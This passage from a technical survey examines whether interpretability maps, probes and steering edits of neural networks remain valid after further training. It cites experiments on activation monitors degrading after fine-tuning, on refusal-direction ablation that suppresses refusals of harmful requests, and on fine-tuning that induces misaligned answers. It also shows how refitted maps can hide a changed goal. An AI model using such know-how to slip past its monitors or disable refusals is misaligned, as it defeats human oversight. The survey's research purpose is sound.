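The conservative upgrade lifts a in one ranking and b in the other. The rankings now disagree about a and b, and about how each of them compares with each of the three x's. The goal model's mispredictions rise from one choice in ten to seven in ten, even though the training carried out the upgrade perfectly.

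With n outcomes in place of the three x's, revision turns one disagreement into 2n + 1. For no other pair of rankings of n + 2 outcomes does the number of disagreements increase by a larger factor. If both rankings have the same best φ-outcome, revision moves it to the top of both, and the number of disagreements cannot rise. If the best φ-outcomes differ, the rankings already disagree about those two, and each of the other n outcomes can add at most two new disagreements. Therefore, λ is exactly 2n + 1.

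The recurrence overestimates the growth in disagreements over several conservative upgrades, though, because each upgrade adds at most 2n, regardless of how many there were before. With 100 outcomes, one disagreement among the 4,950 pairs can become 197, or 4% of all pairs. Under the recurrence, a second upgrade could multiply this by 197 again, but the true limit is 393, plus the commutation errors.

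The two upgrades differ in what the developer has to know beforehand. A conservative upgrade is a radical upgrade by the property "being the best outcome with φ", and which outcome has that property depends on the ranking. If the goal model is wrong about which outcome that is, the developer revises the goal model by one property and trains the network on another. Dropping a goal can cause the same problem. Souza and colleagues model dropping a goal as natural contraction, which raises the best outcomes without φ to share the top place. If a and b are the only outcomes without φ in the example, this contraction also turns one disagreement into seven, counting it as a disagreement when one ranking has a tie and the other has a preference.

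Research on belief revision, or how an agent should change its beliefs given new information, includes a related result for plausibility rankings. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) summarises work by Baltag and Smets on agents that receive a stream of true information. Baltag and Smets proved that, on finite models, radical upgrades lead to the truth under suitable conditions, but the corresponding results fail for conservative upgrades. Their theorems describe how one ranking changes over time and don't compare two rankings, so they don't imply the figures above.

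A developer who prefers conservative upgrades can check before each update whether the network and the goal model have the same best φ-outcome. As long as they do, mistakes elsewhere in the ranking do not multiply.

### An exact match in Hebbian networks

For one class of networks, a theorem gives a revision that matches the training exactly. In *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2024) prove reduction axioms for a learning rule that strengthens the connection between any two neurons that are active together. Their networks are acyclic, every neuron is either on or off, and each layer connects to all later layers.

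A single step of the rule spreads an input A through the network and adds a fixed amount η to the weight between each pair of connected neurons that are both active. Iterated Hebbian learning repeats this step until further repetition no longer changes how any activity spreads. Schultz Kisby and colleagues calculate a sufficient number of steps,

(θ − |N|·w)/η, rounded up, and at least 1.

Here θ is an input large enough to switch a neuron on, |N| is the number of neurons, and w is the lowest sum of negative weights into any neuron. After that many steps, a single strengthened connection outweighs all possible inhibition of the neuron it leads to.

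Write Prop(A) for all the neurons that eventually switch on when A does, and Reach(S) for all the neurons that one can reach from a set S by following connections. The central theorem gives the response to any input B after the network has learned A:

Prop_new(B) = Prop( B ∪ ( Prop(A) ∩ Reach( Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B) ) ) ).

The right-hand side contains only properties of the old network. It describes the trained network's response to B as the old network's response to a larger input, which consists of B and the part of A's pattern downstream of where the two patterns overlap. If the patterns don't overlap, learning A doesn't change the response to B.

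A network with four neurons illustrates the theorem. The inputs a and b feed a middle neuron m, and all three feed an output n. A neuron switches on when its input reaches 1. The weights are 1 from a to m, from b to m and from a to n, −1 from b to n, and 0 from m to n. Input a switches on m and n, while input b switches on only m. With η = 1, learning a takes five steps and raises the weight from m to n to 5. Input b still switches on m, but n now receives −1 + 5 = 4, so it switches on too. We can use the theorem to predict this from the old weights, because the two patterns overlap at m, and n is in a's pattern and downstream of m.

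Schultz Kisby and colleagues interpret the patterns as beliefs about what is typical. If a network switches on the neurons for ψ whenever it receives φ, it treats the typical φ as a ψ. Using reduction axioms, they show that iterated Hebbian learning changes only what the network treats as typical, so they describe it as a kind of plausibility upgrade. Applying the axioms to the beliefs read off before training gives exactly the beliefs read off after training, so the commutation error is 0. They checked the main proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

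However, earlier errors can still grow even when the match during training is exact. Suppose the goal model is a second network, identical to the first except that the weight from b to m is 0. On input b, the two networks originally differ only at m. After both learn a, they differ at m and n, because the patterns for a and b overlap in the first network but not in the second. If ten more neurons lay downstream of m in a's pattern, and b had not switched them on before, the difference would spread to all of them. λ can therefore be well above 1 even though ε is 0. This calculation is not in the paper.

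The result is also far from giving a small goal model of a large network. It concerns plausibility rather than preference, and its axioms use the old network's full pattern of activity and connections, so the description is about as large as the network itself. Schultz Kisby and colleagues leave open how their upgrade relates to known upgrades such as radical upgrades. They conclude that their whole logic is complete by assuming, without proof, that the axioms for its untrained part are complete.

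Networks trained by gradient descent violate most of the theorem's assumptions. Their activations usually take a continuous range of values, and they rarely have connections between all pairs of layers. Gradient training adjusts weights to reduce an error on given examples, whereas the Hebbian rule doesn't use correct answers. Gradient training also proceeds in small steps and stops long before one connection can overwhelm all the others. *Logical Dynamics of Neural Network Learning* (Schultz Kisby, 2024), a talk from the same year, lists single steps, stable versions of Hebbian learning and networks with graded activations as future work, along with the question of what kind of preference upgrade backpropagation is.

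### When no matching revision is known

One objection to the whole approach is that the recurrence requires a revision R_t of the goal model for each training run, but nobody knows which revision corresponds to a thousand gradient steps on a set of conversations. Without R_t, the commutation error is undefined, and if R_t is chosen arbitrarily, the error may be so large that the bound is useless.

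A developer who compares the rankings before and after training can always find radical upgrades with a commutation error of 0, because such upgrades can turn any ranking of outcomes into any other. Three are enough for eight outcomes. The developer labels each outcome with its place in the new ranking, written in binary from 000 for the best to 111 for the worst. They then promote the outcomes whose last digit is 0, next those whose middle digit is 0, and finally those whose first digit is 0. This is a radix sort, and it needs only ten upgrades for 1,000 outcomes. But finding the upgrades requires the finished network, so they can't be used to predict anything about the next run.

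Aravanis offers a more substantial reply for networks with binary inputs and outputs. He represents what such a network computes as a set of logical beliefs, and treats training by backpropagation as a gradual series of changes to that set. He shows that radical upgrades, together with moderate contraction, a corresponding operation for giving beliefs up, can model these changes. This weakens the claim that backpropagation and belief revision are unrelated. But the beliefs describe only the relation between inputs and outputs, so the result does not cover an internal variable such as *Preference*. To make a forecast, the developer would also still need to know before training which beliefs the network will revise.

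A developer can also define ε by comparing the trained network with the intended revision. Suppose a fine-tuning run is meant to produce a radical upgrade by honesty. The developer records the network's 28 choices between pairs of outcomes, works out on paper how the upgrade would change them, trains the network and records its choices again. If five of the trained network's choices differ from the ones worked out on paper, the commutation error is 5. This method requires no theory of how gradient descent revises goals, and it measures how far the training missed its aim, which the developer wants to know anyway.

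The measurement may well show that the bound is too weak to use. With ε = 5 and r = 3, the network and the goal model can disagree about 15 of the 28 pairs. A measurement on past runs is also only an estimate for future ones. It is more convincing if the developer chooses the form of the revision first, then tests it on runs not used to make that choice. Replacing the goal model with whatever the experimenter reads off after each run would reduce the measured error to 0, but the goal model would no longer record what the developer intended.

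Some changes in preference do not correspond to any revision of a ranking. Chang (2026), in *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting*, uses a well-known experiment on how people choose between two treatments for a disease that threatens 600 people. One treatment is certain to save 200, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the first when told how many would survive, and the second when told how many would die. In Chang's account, their ranking of the outcomes stays the same (saving 600 is better than saving 200, which is better than saving none), but they switch from comparing the worst possible results to comparing the best ones.

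Chang proves that changing the ranking of single outcomes cannot reproduce such a switch, as long as the rule for comparing sets of outcomes agrees with the ranking when each set contains only one outcome. If fine-tuning makes a network bolder in this way, every preference upgrade leaves a positive commutation error on choices between gambles. An experimenter who offers only pairs of guaranteed outcomes will measure ε = 0 and miss the change.

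Chang's logic treats the rule for comparing sets as a separate part of the model, which can change while the ranking stays fixed. A developer could likewise add a variable for the network's attitude to risk to the goal model and revise it along with the ranking. The distance between goal models must then also count choices between gambles, and the developer must recalculate λ, because a radical upgrade can increase disagreement about gambles, though never about single outcomes. Suppose two rankings, from best to worst, are p, q, s and q, p, s, and the agent compares gambles by their worst results. Both rankings rate a gamble between p and s the same as a gamble between q and s, since the worst result of each is s. After a radical upgrade moves s to the top, the worst results are p and q, and the two rankings disagree about which gamble is better.

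## Keeping the map fixed or fitting it again

After an update, a developer can keep the old abstraction map or fit a new one to the updated network. Training may move a variable to other neurons without changing what the network computes. The measured error can then be large under the old map, which still points to the original neurons, and zero under a new map that locates the variable correctly. But a developer who refits after every update may also find a map that fits well even though the network no longer works the way the high-level model describes.

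### A hidden layer that rotates

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs is enough to show the problem. None of the works cited here contains this example. The hidden layer rotates the input x = (x₁, x₂) by an angle φ, and the output layer rotates it back:

h = R(φ)x, y = R(−φ)h = x.

The high-level model has two variables, V₁ = x₁ and V₂ = x₂, and outputs both. At first φ is 0, so the first hidden unit holds V₁, the second holds V₂, and the match is exact. Training then changes φ, but the output is still x for every input, so no test of ordinary behaviour can detect the change.

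Now take a base input b and a source input s, and copy the first hidden unit from the source run into the base run. Let d = s − b, and let E be the matrix that keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. The high-level model predicts (s₁, b₂), which is b + Ed. In the network, the patched hidden layer is R(φ)b + E R(φ)d, so the output is b + R(−φ) E R(φ)d. Multiplying out the matrices gives the error:

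[R(−φ) E R(φ) − E] d = −sin φ · (d₁ sin φ + d₂ cos φ, d₁ cos φ − d₂ sin φ).

The cross terms cancel in the squared length of the vector on the right, leaving d₁² + d₂². The error is therefore exactly |sin φ| times the distance between the two inputs. Patching the second unit instead only reverses the sign of the error.

Suppose each update turns the hidden layer by 0.01 radian and the inputs are one unit apart. If the turns go left or right at random, the root-mean-square error after T updates is √(½(1 − cos(0.02)ᵀ)).

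| Updates | Error, all turns in one direction | Error, random turns (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| 157 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 314 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Each update moves the patched output by sin 0.01, so the chained bound after 100 updates is 1.00 in both columns. This bound is close to the true error when all turns are in the same direction, but ten times the true error when their directions are random.

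After 314 updates in one direction, the hidden layer has rotated half a turn and the error is almost zero again, but the first unit now holds −x₁. Interchange interventions succeed because the values from the source run have also changed sign, but reading V₁ directly from the first unit gives the wrong sign every time.

### What a new map can restore

To refit the map in this example, the developer rotates the hidden activations back by φ before reading or patching them. The patched output is then b + Ed, as predicted, and the error is zero for every φ. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives the general rule that an exact abstraction stays exact when combined with a one-to-one change of coordinates, so it carries over to the network in its new coordinates. Similarly, if the abstraction is only approximate, refitting can return the error to its value before the update,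 provided that the update only changes the coordinates of the hidden layer and the developer's class of maps includes the reverse change.

If the class of candidate maps includes the old map, the best new map has an error no higher than the frozen one on the same interventions. The difference between the two errors is the part of the frozen map's error that a change of coordinates can explain. Sometimes this difference is zero. For example, after the small last-layer change that made the thirteen-variable network always answer True, no new map of its hidden layer can correct the answers.

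### Drift along equally good solutions

Real training does produce rotations like these. Neuroscientists call long-term changes in neural activity while performance stays stable representational drift, and artificial networks show it too. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analyses a network much like the one above, with two linear layers that learn to reproduce their input. Multiplying the first layer by an invertible matrix and the second by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, narrows the equally good solutions to those that differ by a rotation of the hidden layer. These solutions form a surface in weight space.

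Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random sample, so the weights keep moving after the network has learned the task. When a step takes them off the surface, later gradients pull them back, so the variance of their distance from it stays proportional to the learning rate η. Nothing pulls them back along the surface, so they move along it like a random walk. The gradient along the surface is proportional to the distance from it, so the mean squared step along the surface is proportional to η² times that variance, or η³.

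For n independent, normally distributed inputs and weight decay γ, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov derive the rate at which one hidden representation turns towards another. The mean squared angle grows by 2D per training step, where

D = η³γ⁴(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ)).

With two inputs and η = γ = 0.1, the formula gives a typical rotation of 0.01 radian after 1,800 steps and 0.10 radian after 180,000. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov use these values of η and γ in one simulation, but the calculation for two inputs is not theirs. An update in the random column of the table would correspond to about 1,800 gradient steps. With half the learning rate, the same rotation takes eight times as many steps.

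If one input makes up a small share a of the training data, its representation drifts at a rate proportional to 1 + 1.75a, while those of the other inputs drift at a rate proportional to 1 + 3a. Showing an input more often therefore makes its representation drift faster than it would at a = 0, though more slowly than the others.

Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, extends the theory to four kinds of network, two of which learn by Hebbian rules. The drift rate is proportional to η³ when the noise along the surface vanishes at the solution. Otherwise it is proportional to η², and with random noise added directly to the weights it can be proportional to η. If the learning rate η falls like 1/√t and the fluctuations shrink along with it, the random walk eventually stalls under cubic scaling, because the sum of η³ over the updates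 is finite, but it never stalls under quadratic scaling, because the sum of η² is infinite.

Pashakhanloo also found that inputs a network learns to ignore can drive the drift. In an autoencoder, which compresses and then reconstructs its input, the drift is faster when the network discards more input dimensions or when those dimensions have higher variance. The drift rate is zero when the network discards nothing. Simulations of a small non-linear network showed the same effect of variance. Fine-tuning on data unrelated to *Preference* could therefore rotate the neurons that encode it.

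The derivations assume linear networks, small learning rates and an unchanging stream of data after the network has learned its task. A fine-tuning run meant to change the network's behaviour violates the last assumption. If its gradients keep pointing the same way, the middle column of the table is more applicable.

### Drift that a rotation cannot undo

In the theory above, the drift is a rotation, so a developer can follow it by refitting only the rotation. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a different kind of drift. Its simplest network encodes a direction on a circle with four ReLU neurons, which respond most strongly to east, north, west and south. Turning all four preferred directions by 45 degrees gives an equally good code, because a linear output layer can recover the direction from either. But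 no rotation of the activations turns one code into the other, because a rotation preserves inner products, and the inner product between the activations for an eastward and a northward input rises from 0 to 0.5. In simulations of this network, continued training moved it from one such code to another without settling.

Whether this breaks a linear map depends on the high-level variable. The east–west coordinate is a weighted sum of the four activations both before and after the turn, so refitting the linear map can recover it. Suppose instead that the variable is how far east the input lies, with zero for anything to the west. Before the turn, the east neuron's activation equals this variable. The variable has a kink at due north and due south, but after the turn the neurons have kinks only on the diagonals, so no weighted sum of their activations can reproduce it.

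A linear refit may therefore fail because of a harmless change in how the network encodes information, so a developer who sees one fail has a good reason to try a more flexible map.

### Maps that fit almost anything

If the map may be any one-to-one function of a layer's activations, a perfect fit almost always exists. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this for any network and any algorithm under five assumptions:

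- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs give different activations in every layer;
- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network's layers can accommodate the order of the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

The second assumption roughly means that the activations identify the input. A complicated enough map can then compute the algorithm's variables from the input, even if the network never does. After an interchange intervention, the map has to translate the new combination of values back into activations, and the third assumption ensures that some activations produce the predicted output.

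Such a map may be impossible to learn in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks as maps. On hierarchical equality with a small network, the accuracy of linear maps fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the equality variables are harder to reach there. Non-linear maps had nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. The most complex maps scored above 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

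They also tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, the order in which the names appear. The largest model began to learn this task only around training step 3,000, but a non-linear map with eight layers reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, including before the first step. Linear maps roughly tracked the model's own performance and came close to a perfect fit only at the end.

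The most relevant experiment for refitting compares two algorithms for one task. The input is three pairs, and the answer is True if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does. One algorithm first checks whether the left and middle pairs both match, and whether the middle and right pairs both match. The other first checks whether the middle pair matches, and whether at least one outer pair matches. Sutter and colleagues trained two networks, one to use each algorithm. With linear maps, the algorithm a network had learned scored perfectly in the trained layer, while the alternative scored about 0.75 in one network and 0.65 in the other. With non-linear maps, these differences almost disappeared.

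They did not train a single network to switch from one algorithm to the other. But if an update caused such a switch, a developer who refitted a linear map would probably see the score fall to around 0.65 or 0.75. With a refitted flexible map, the score would probably not change, so the developer would miss a switch that the test should detect.

A low score after refitting can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues repeated the language-model experiment with five differently seeded versions of the largest model, and they found no good map for one that had learned the task. They attribute this to the training of the map. In other runs, accuracy stayed low for a long time and then jumped, so a developer who stopped fitting early would have reported a failure. Each fit used a million interventions twice, so refitting after every update would take a lot of compute.

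### A good fit with a different meaning

A refitted score can also stay high, even with a simple map, because the map now points to a different variable. Suppose neuron p encodes which parcel an agent wants, as +1 or −1, and drives its choice. Neuron c encodes a cue, such as the colour of a label, that has so far always agreed with the preference. Fine-tuning then connects the choice to c and disconnects p. With the frozen map, patching p no longer changes the choice, so the developer sees the failure. Refitting assigns *Preference* to c, and every interchange intervention succeeds again, so the goal model looks intact even though the agent now follows the label.

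The scale of a variable can also change unnoticed. Suppose *Belief* in the goal model and an activation in the network both take the values 0.9 and 0.1. After an update, the activation takes the values 0.6 and 0.4, but the agent still chooses whichever door is more likely. A frozen map gives an error of 0.3 in *Belief*, while a refitted map removes the error by translating 0.6 to 0.9. The refitted map is right if the network has only rescaled the activation. But if the network has become less confident, the frozen map is right, and a guarantee about what the agent does when it is unsure may no longer hold. Interchange-intervention accuracy cannot distinguish the two cases unless some output depends on the degree of confidence, such as how much the agent would bet.

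### Restricting the class of maps

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as the invertible linear maps to which Grant and colleagues limit themselves. This rules out the worst overfitting, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce a perfect score for a variable the network does not use.

Their thought experiment concerns a language model in which one neuron, g, is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and has no effect on anything. Another direction, n, determines the verb, which is singular when n is negative and plural when it is positive. Both "the man" and "the woman" give n = −1. An invertible linear map describes the layer by the coordinates g and n − g. Replacing g while keeping n − g fixed changes n by the same amount as g, so copying g from "the woman" into a sentence about "the man"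 raises n from −1 to +1 and makes the verb plural. Gender then appears to control the verb, but only because of the coordinates the map uses.

Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. They prove that a linear map can always combine the two if the inputs are separated widely enough, and that a rotation can do the same under stricter assumptions.

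They found a realistic case in Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters that adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. The high-level variable records whether the units digits produce a carry. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. They did not find this variable with rotations alone, but they did with rotations followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates, which also worked on held-out sums.

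The researchers then moved the activations across the plane of those two coordinates. Inputs with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by ten along the other. By contrast, in the smaller model Pythia-1B, which plausibly uses the grammatical number of the subject, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. Deleting the plane from Llama lowered its addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting random planes left it at 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model does not need the plane, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

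Deleting the fitted directions is a useful check after a refit, but it would not expose the label-following agent, which does need c. A better error measure does not solve the problem on its own either. Méloux and colleagues note that their Causal Abstraction Error scores a given map and does not stop anyone from making the map complicated enough to pass. Assigning separate neurons to each variable, disturbing the unmapped neurons and intervening on several variables at once all make such a map harder to construct, but not impossible.

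### Held-out interventions

Another reply is to fit the map on some interventions and score it on others. Sutter and colleagues did this throughout their 2025 experiments, so their high scores on untrained networks come from held-out data. But their language-model test set reused the training set's names in different sentences. When they tested on new names, they could no longer align the untrained model, even with a complex map. The fully trained model still matched perfectly under a non-linear map and fairly well under a linear one.

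Held-out interventions are therefore much more informative when they differ in content from the ones used for fitting. Testing with new names exposes a map that depends on particular names. New inputs of the usual kind would not expose the parasite feature in Llama, which also works on new sums, or the label-following agent, whose label agrees with its preference on all such inputs. To detect that agent, the developer needs inputs where the label and the preference disagree.

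### Limiting how far the map may move

A developer can also limit how much each refit may change the map. None of the works cited here tests such a limit, but its effect can be calculated in the rotation example. If the network turns by 0.01 radian per update and the map may turn by 0.01 radian or more, the refitted error stays at zero. If the map may turn by only 0.008 radian and all turns go the same way, the map falls behind the network by 0.002 radian per update. The error after 100 updates is then 0.20, compared with 0.84 for a fixed map.

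The limit also stops the map from jumping to an unrelated variable. In the label example, *Preference* starts at p, and reaching c takes a quarter turn. With a limit of 0.01 radian, the first refit after the switch barely improves the fit, so the failure remains visible.

But a long series of small refits can still reach the wrong variable, and the map doesn't have to turn all the way. If it has turned by θ from p towards c, patching along the new direction moves c by sin θ (sin θ + cos θ) times the difference between the source and base values. The choice flips once this factor exceeds ½, which happens when θ is more than 22.5 degrees, or 0.39 radian, so forty refits are enough for a perfect score.

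To prevent this, the developer can also limit the total turn since someone last checked the variable's meaning. A large total does not prove that the meaning has changed, because the harmless rotation can also produce one, but the direction and speed of the turn are informative. Forty random turns of 0.01 radian typically add up to about 0.06 radian, so a map that has turned by 0.4 radian in forty refits almost certainly has not followed a random walk. The developer then has reason to test inputs on which the old variable and its likely substitutes disagree.

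## Experiments on networks that were trained further

The experiments described here measure proxies for abstraction error. Some track a circuit, a small set of a network's components that can perform a task without the rest. Others track a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations, or a steering direction, along which researchers can shift activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. None of them runs the most direct test of the bounds, which would fix one high-level model and one abstraction map, keep training the network, and repeat the same interchange interventions at every checkpoint.

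Circuits and probes correspond to parts of the abstraction map τ. A circuit identifies the components that matter, and a probe reads a variable's value. Neither includes the high-level model's predictions about interventions, so an update can make those predictions wrong while the circuit or probe remains valid, or invalidate the circuit or probe while the predictions remain correct.

### Circuits that kept working

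*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared the language model Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user conversations. Goat-7B was fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. FLoat-7B was also fine-tuned on arithmetic, but without LoRA. The test task was to name what is in one of seven boxes, given a prompt that lists the contents of all seven.

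In Llama-7B, the researchers found 72 attention heads (components that move information between words) that do this as well as the full model does. They then ran the same 72 heads in the other models and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average.

| Model | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
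| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored at most 0.01. With 500 test prompts, the gap for Vicuna-7B is within sampling error, but the gaps of nine and ten points for the arithmetic models are not. The old circuit became more accurate in those two models but accounted for a smaller share of their accuracy. A new search in each of them found 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72. The ratio is also a lenient measure because it compares only total scores, so the circuit and the full model could be right on different prompts.

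A second experiment comes closest to measuring abstraction error. Prakash and colleagues hypothesised that the network encodes the position of the correct object in the list and then retrieves the object at that position. To test this, they ran the network on one list, copied the outputs of selected heads into a run on another list, and counted how often the network output the predicted object. For example, if the answer for the first list was its third object, the network should output the third object of the second list.

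The heads were selected in Llama-7B and reused in the other models, so the score is in effect the IIA of a frozen map. The score did not fall after fine-tuning. The heads that carry position scored about the same in Vicuna-7B and Goat-7B as in Llama-7B, and higher in FLoat-7B. The heads that fetch the object scored higher in all three, by as much as 20% in Goat-7B. However, the experiment has only one measurement before fine-tuning and one after, and nothing in the training data seems to have worked against the mechanism.

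Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, followed a circuit for longer. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 small on a task it could already do, completing sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with the name that occurs only once. The score is the logit of that name minus the logit of the repeated name.

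At seven points between 1 and 100 epochs, they searched for the circuit again and reported the difference between its score and the original circuit's score in the same fine-tuned network. The table shows how far the original circuit fell short of the full model, calculated from these differences. The calculation assumes that the new circuit always scored higher than the original, as their interpretation of the difference implies.

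| Epochs | Full model | Original circuit | Shortfall | Share of full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 0.46 | 13% |
| 1 | 6.32 | 5.02 | 1.30 | 21% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 9.30 | 2.26 | 20% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 13.78 | 1.73 | 11% |
| 15 | 16.77 | 15.82 | 0.95 | 6% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.08 | 0.39 | 2% |
| 50 | 22.87 | 22.40 | 0.47 | 2% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.24 | 0.59 | 2% |

The shortfall grew for three epochs and then shrank until the old circuit described the network better than it had before training. Linear extrapolation from the first three epochs would have predicted a shortfall of about 60 after 100 epochs, more than twice the full model's score. But this is a favourable case, because the network was trained to do exactly what the circuit does.

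The original heads became stronger, and new heads began to perform the same functions. Some heads also changed function. Head 10 in layer 10, for instance, had been a backup that copied the right name only when the main heads failed. After three epochs it always copied the name, and its contribution to the right name's logit had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. A map that labels this head as a backup would therefore have become wrong while the circuit's overall score improved.

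### The same heads in new roles

Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 small on corrupted versions of the task. In one version, every sentence ended with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs, the average score dropped from 3.55 to −11.06. Most of the changes were in the original circuit, where the heads that had copied the right name now copied the repeated one. Other heads, which had lowered the right name's logit, now lowered the repeated name's. An earlier list of the important heads would still have been roughly correct after this update, but a description of their roles would not.

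In another version, the sentences ended with a random name. After three epochs, the copying heads had lost their function, but the network could still give the right answer. For one test sentence, it ranked "Mary" first with a logit of 21.70, just ahead of "Elizabeth", a name not in the sentence, with 21.40. Checking only the network's answer would have missed the damage, but the small logit gap would have been a warning.

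When the researchers trained the corrupted networks on the correct sentences, the original roles came back within a few epochs and were stronger than before. They saw the same pattern in a second circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year. A developer who tested only before the corruption and after the retraining would not know that the high-level model had been wrong in between.

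### An edit that survived while the behaviour returned

A steering direction can also outlast its effect. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, worked with five language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They computed a direction d for refusal by subtracting the average activation on prompts without the behaviour from the average on prompts that elicit it. They then removed this direction from every weight matrix W that writes to the network's main stream of activations:

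W′ = W − d dᵀW.

They removed the direction completely in the three Llama models and only weakened it in the other two. A second edit amplified a direction for short answers. They then trained all the weights of each edited model further, either with 1,024 steps of supervised fine-tuning on general instructions or with about 420 steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The table gives averages over the five models.

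| | Before the edit | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on harmful requests | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Length of answers (tokens) | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the edit's effect on refusal, although only about 0.1% of the training examples were refusals. None of the 20 runs undid more than 0.79% of the edit in the weights. Across runs, the amount of the behaviour that returned did not correlate significantly with the amount of the direction that returned (r = 0.23). The two kinds of training used different data, so Glass and colleagues do not attribute the difference between them to the training method.

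The edit can be understood as an intervention built into the weights that sets a refusal variable to "off", so the high-level prediction is that the network will comply. In the three Llama models, this prediction was wrong for 1% to 8% of harmful requests before the further training and 45% to 63% after it, even though the intervention was still almost entirely in place.

To measure abstraction error, a developer would usually train the intact network and intervene afterwards. In these experiments the intervention was active during training, so the network could adapt to it, and the figures are therefore not comparable to that usual measurement. Glass and colleagues also did not steer along the same direction again after training to test whether it still affected refusal. They suspect that it no longer does, because the network has learned another way to refuse.

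### Old activations in an updated network

The one-update bound has one term for changes in how the later layers respond and another for changes in the inserted values. Loos and Eberle (2026) measured something close to both in *KV-Cache Patching*.

When a language model processes text, it stores each token's keys and values in a KV cache, which later tokens use through attention. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, using LoRA for one epoch. The training sets for habits such as always answering in German had 3,000 or 4,000 examples. They then had the fine-tuned model answer using the original model's cache of the prompt, and the original model answer using the fine-tuned model's cache.

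The habits mostly vanished when the fine-tuned model used the original model's cache of the prompt, and mostly appeared when the original model used the fine-tuned model's cache. Skills such as extracting records in a fixed format largely persisted when the fine-tuned model used the original cache, and mostly did not transfer to the original model when it used the fine-tuned cache. The change in the stored values therefore explains nearly all of the change in behaviour for German, but most of the change in the skills comes from how the updated weights use those values.

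Harmful dispositions behaved like the habits. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none when it used its own cache, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far.

The balance between the two terms depends on the size of the update. With LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B stopped answering in German when it used the original cache. It still answered in German 64% of the time at 10⁻⁴ and 86% at 2 × 10⁻⁴. Larger updates therefore changed the later computation as well as the stored values.

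If a developer reruns an old test after a small update that adds a habit, source activations saved before the update would make the network look unchanged, while newly recorded ones would reveal the habit. The experiment does not measure abstraction error, because it compares two networks without a high-level model and replaces the whole cache instead of a single variable.

The original network can often use the fine-tuned network's activations without any translation. Prakash and colleagues saw this when they copied the outputs of the object-fetching heads from Goat-7B and FLoat-7B into Llama-7B, which raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models. A frozen map could not work if fine-tuning always changed the format of the activations.

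### Probes before and after realignment

Probes provide a clearer test of frozen and refitted maps. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Duan measured the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one; random guessing gives 0.5.

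Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 16 of 840 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and training sample. Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered it by that much in 43% of combinations, and in 54% when the training started from a quantized model. About one in seven fine-tuned combinations ended with an AUC below 0.70.

The damage varied greatly with what the probe was meant to detect. These figures cover all twelve updates.

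| Probe for | Median AUC before | Median change | Falls of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Requests the model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |

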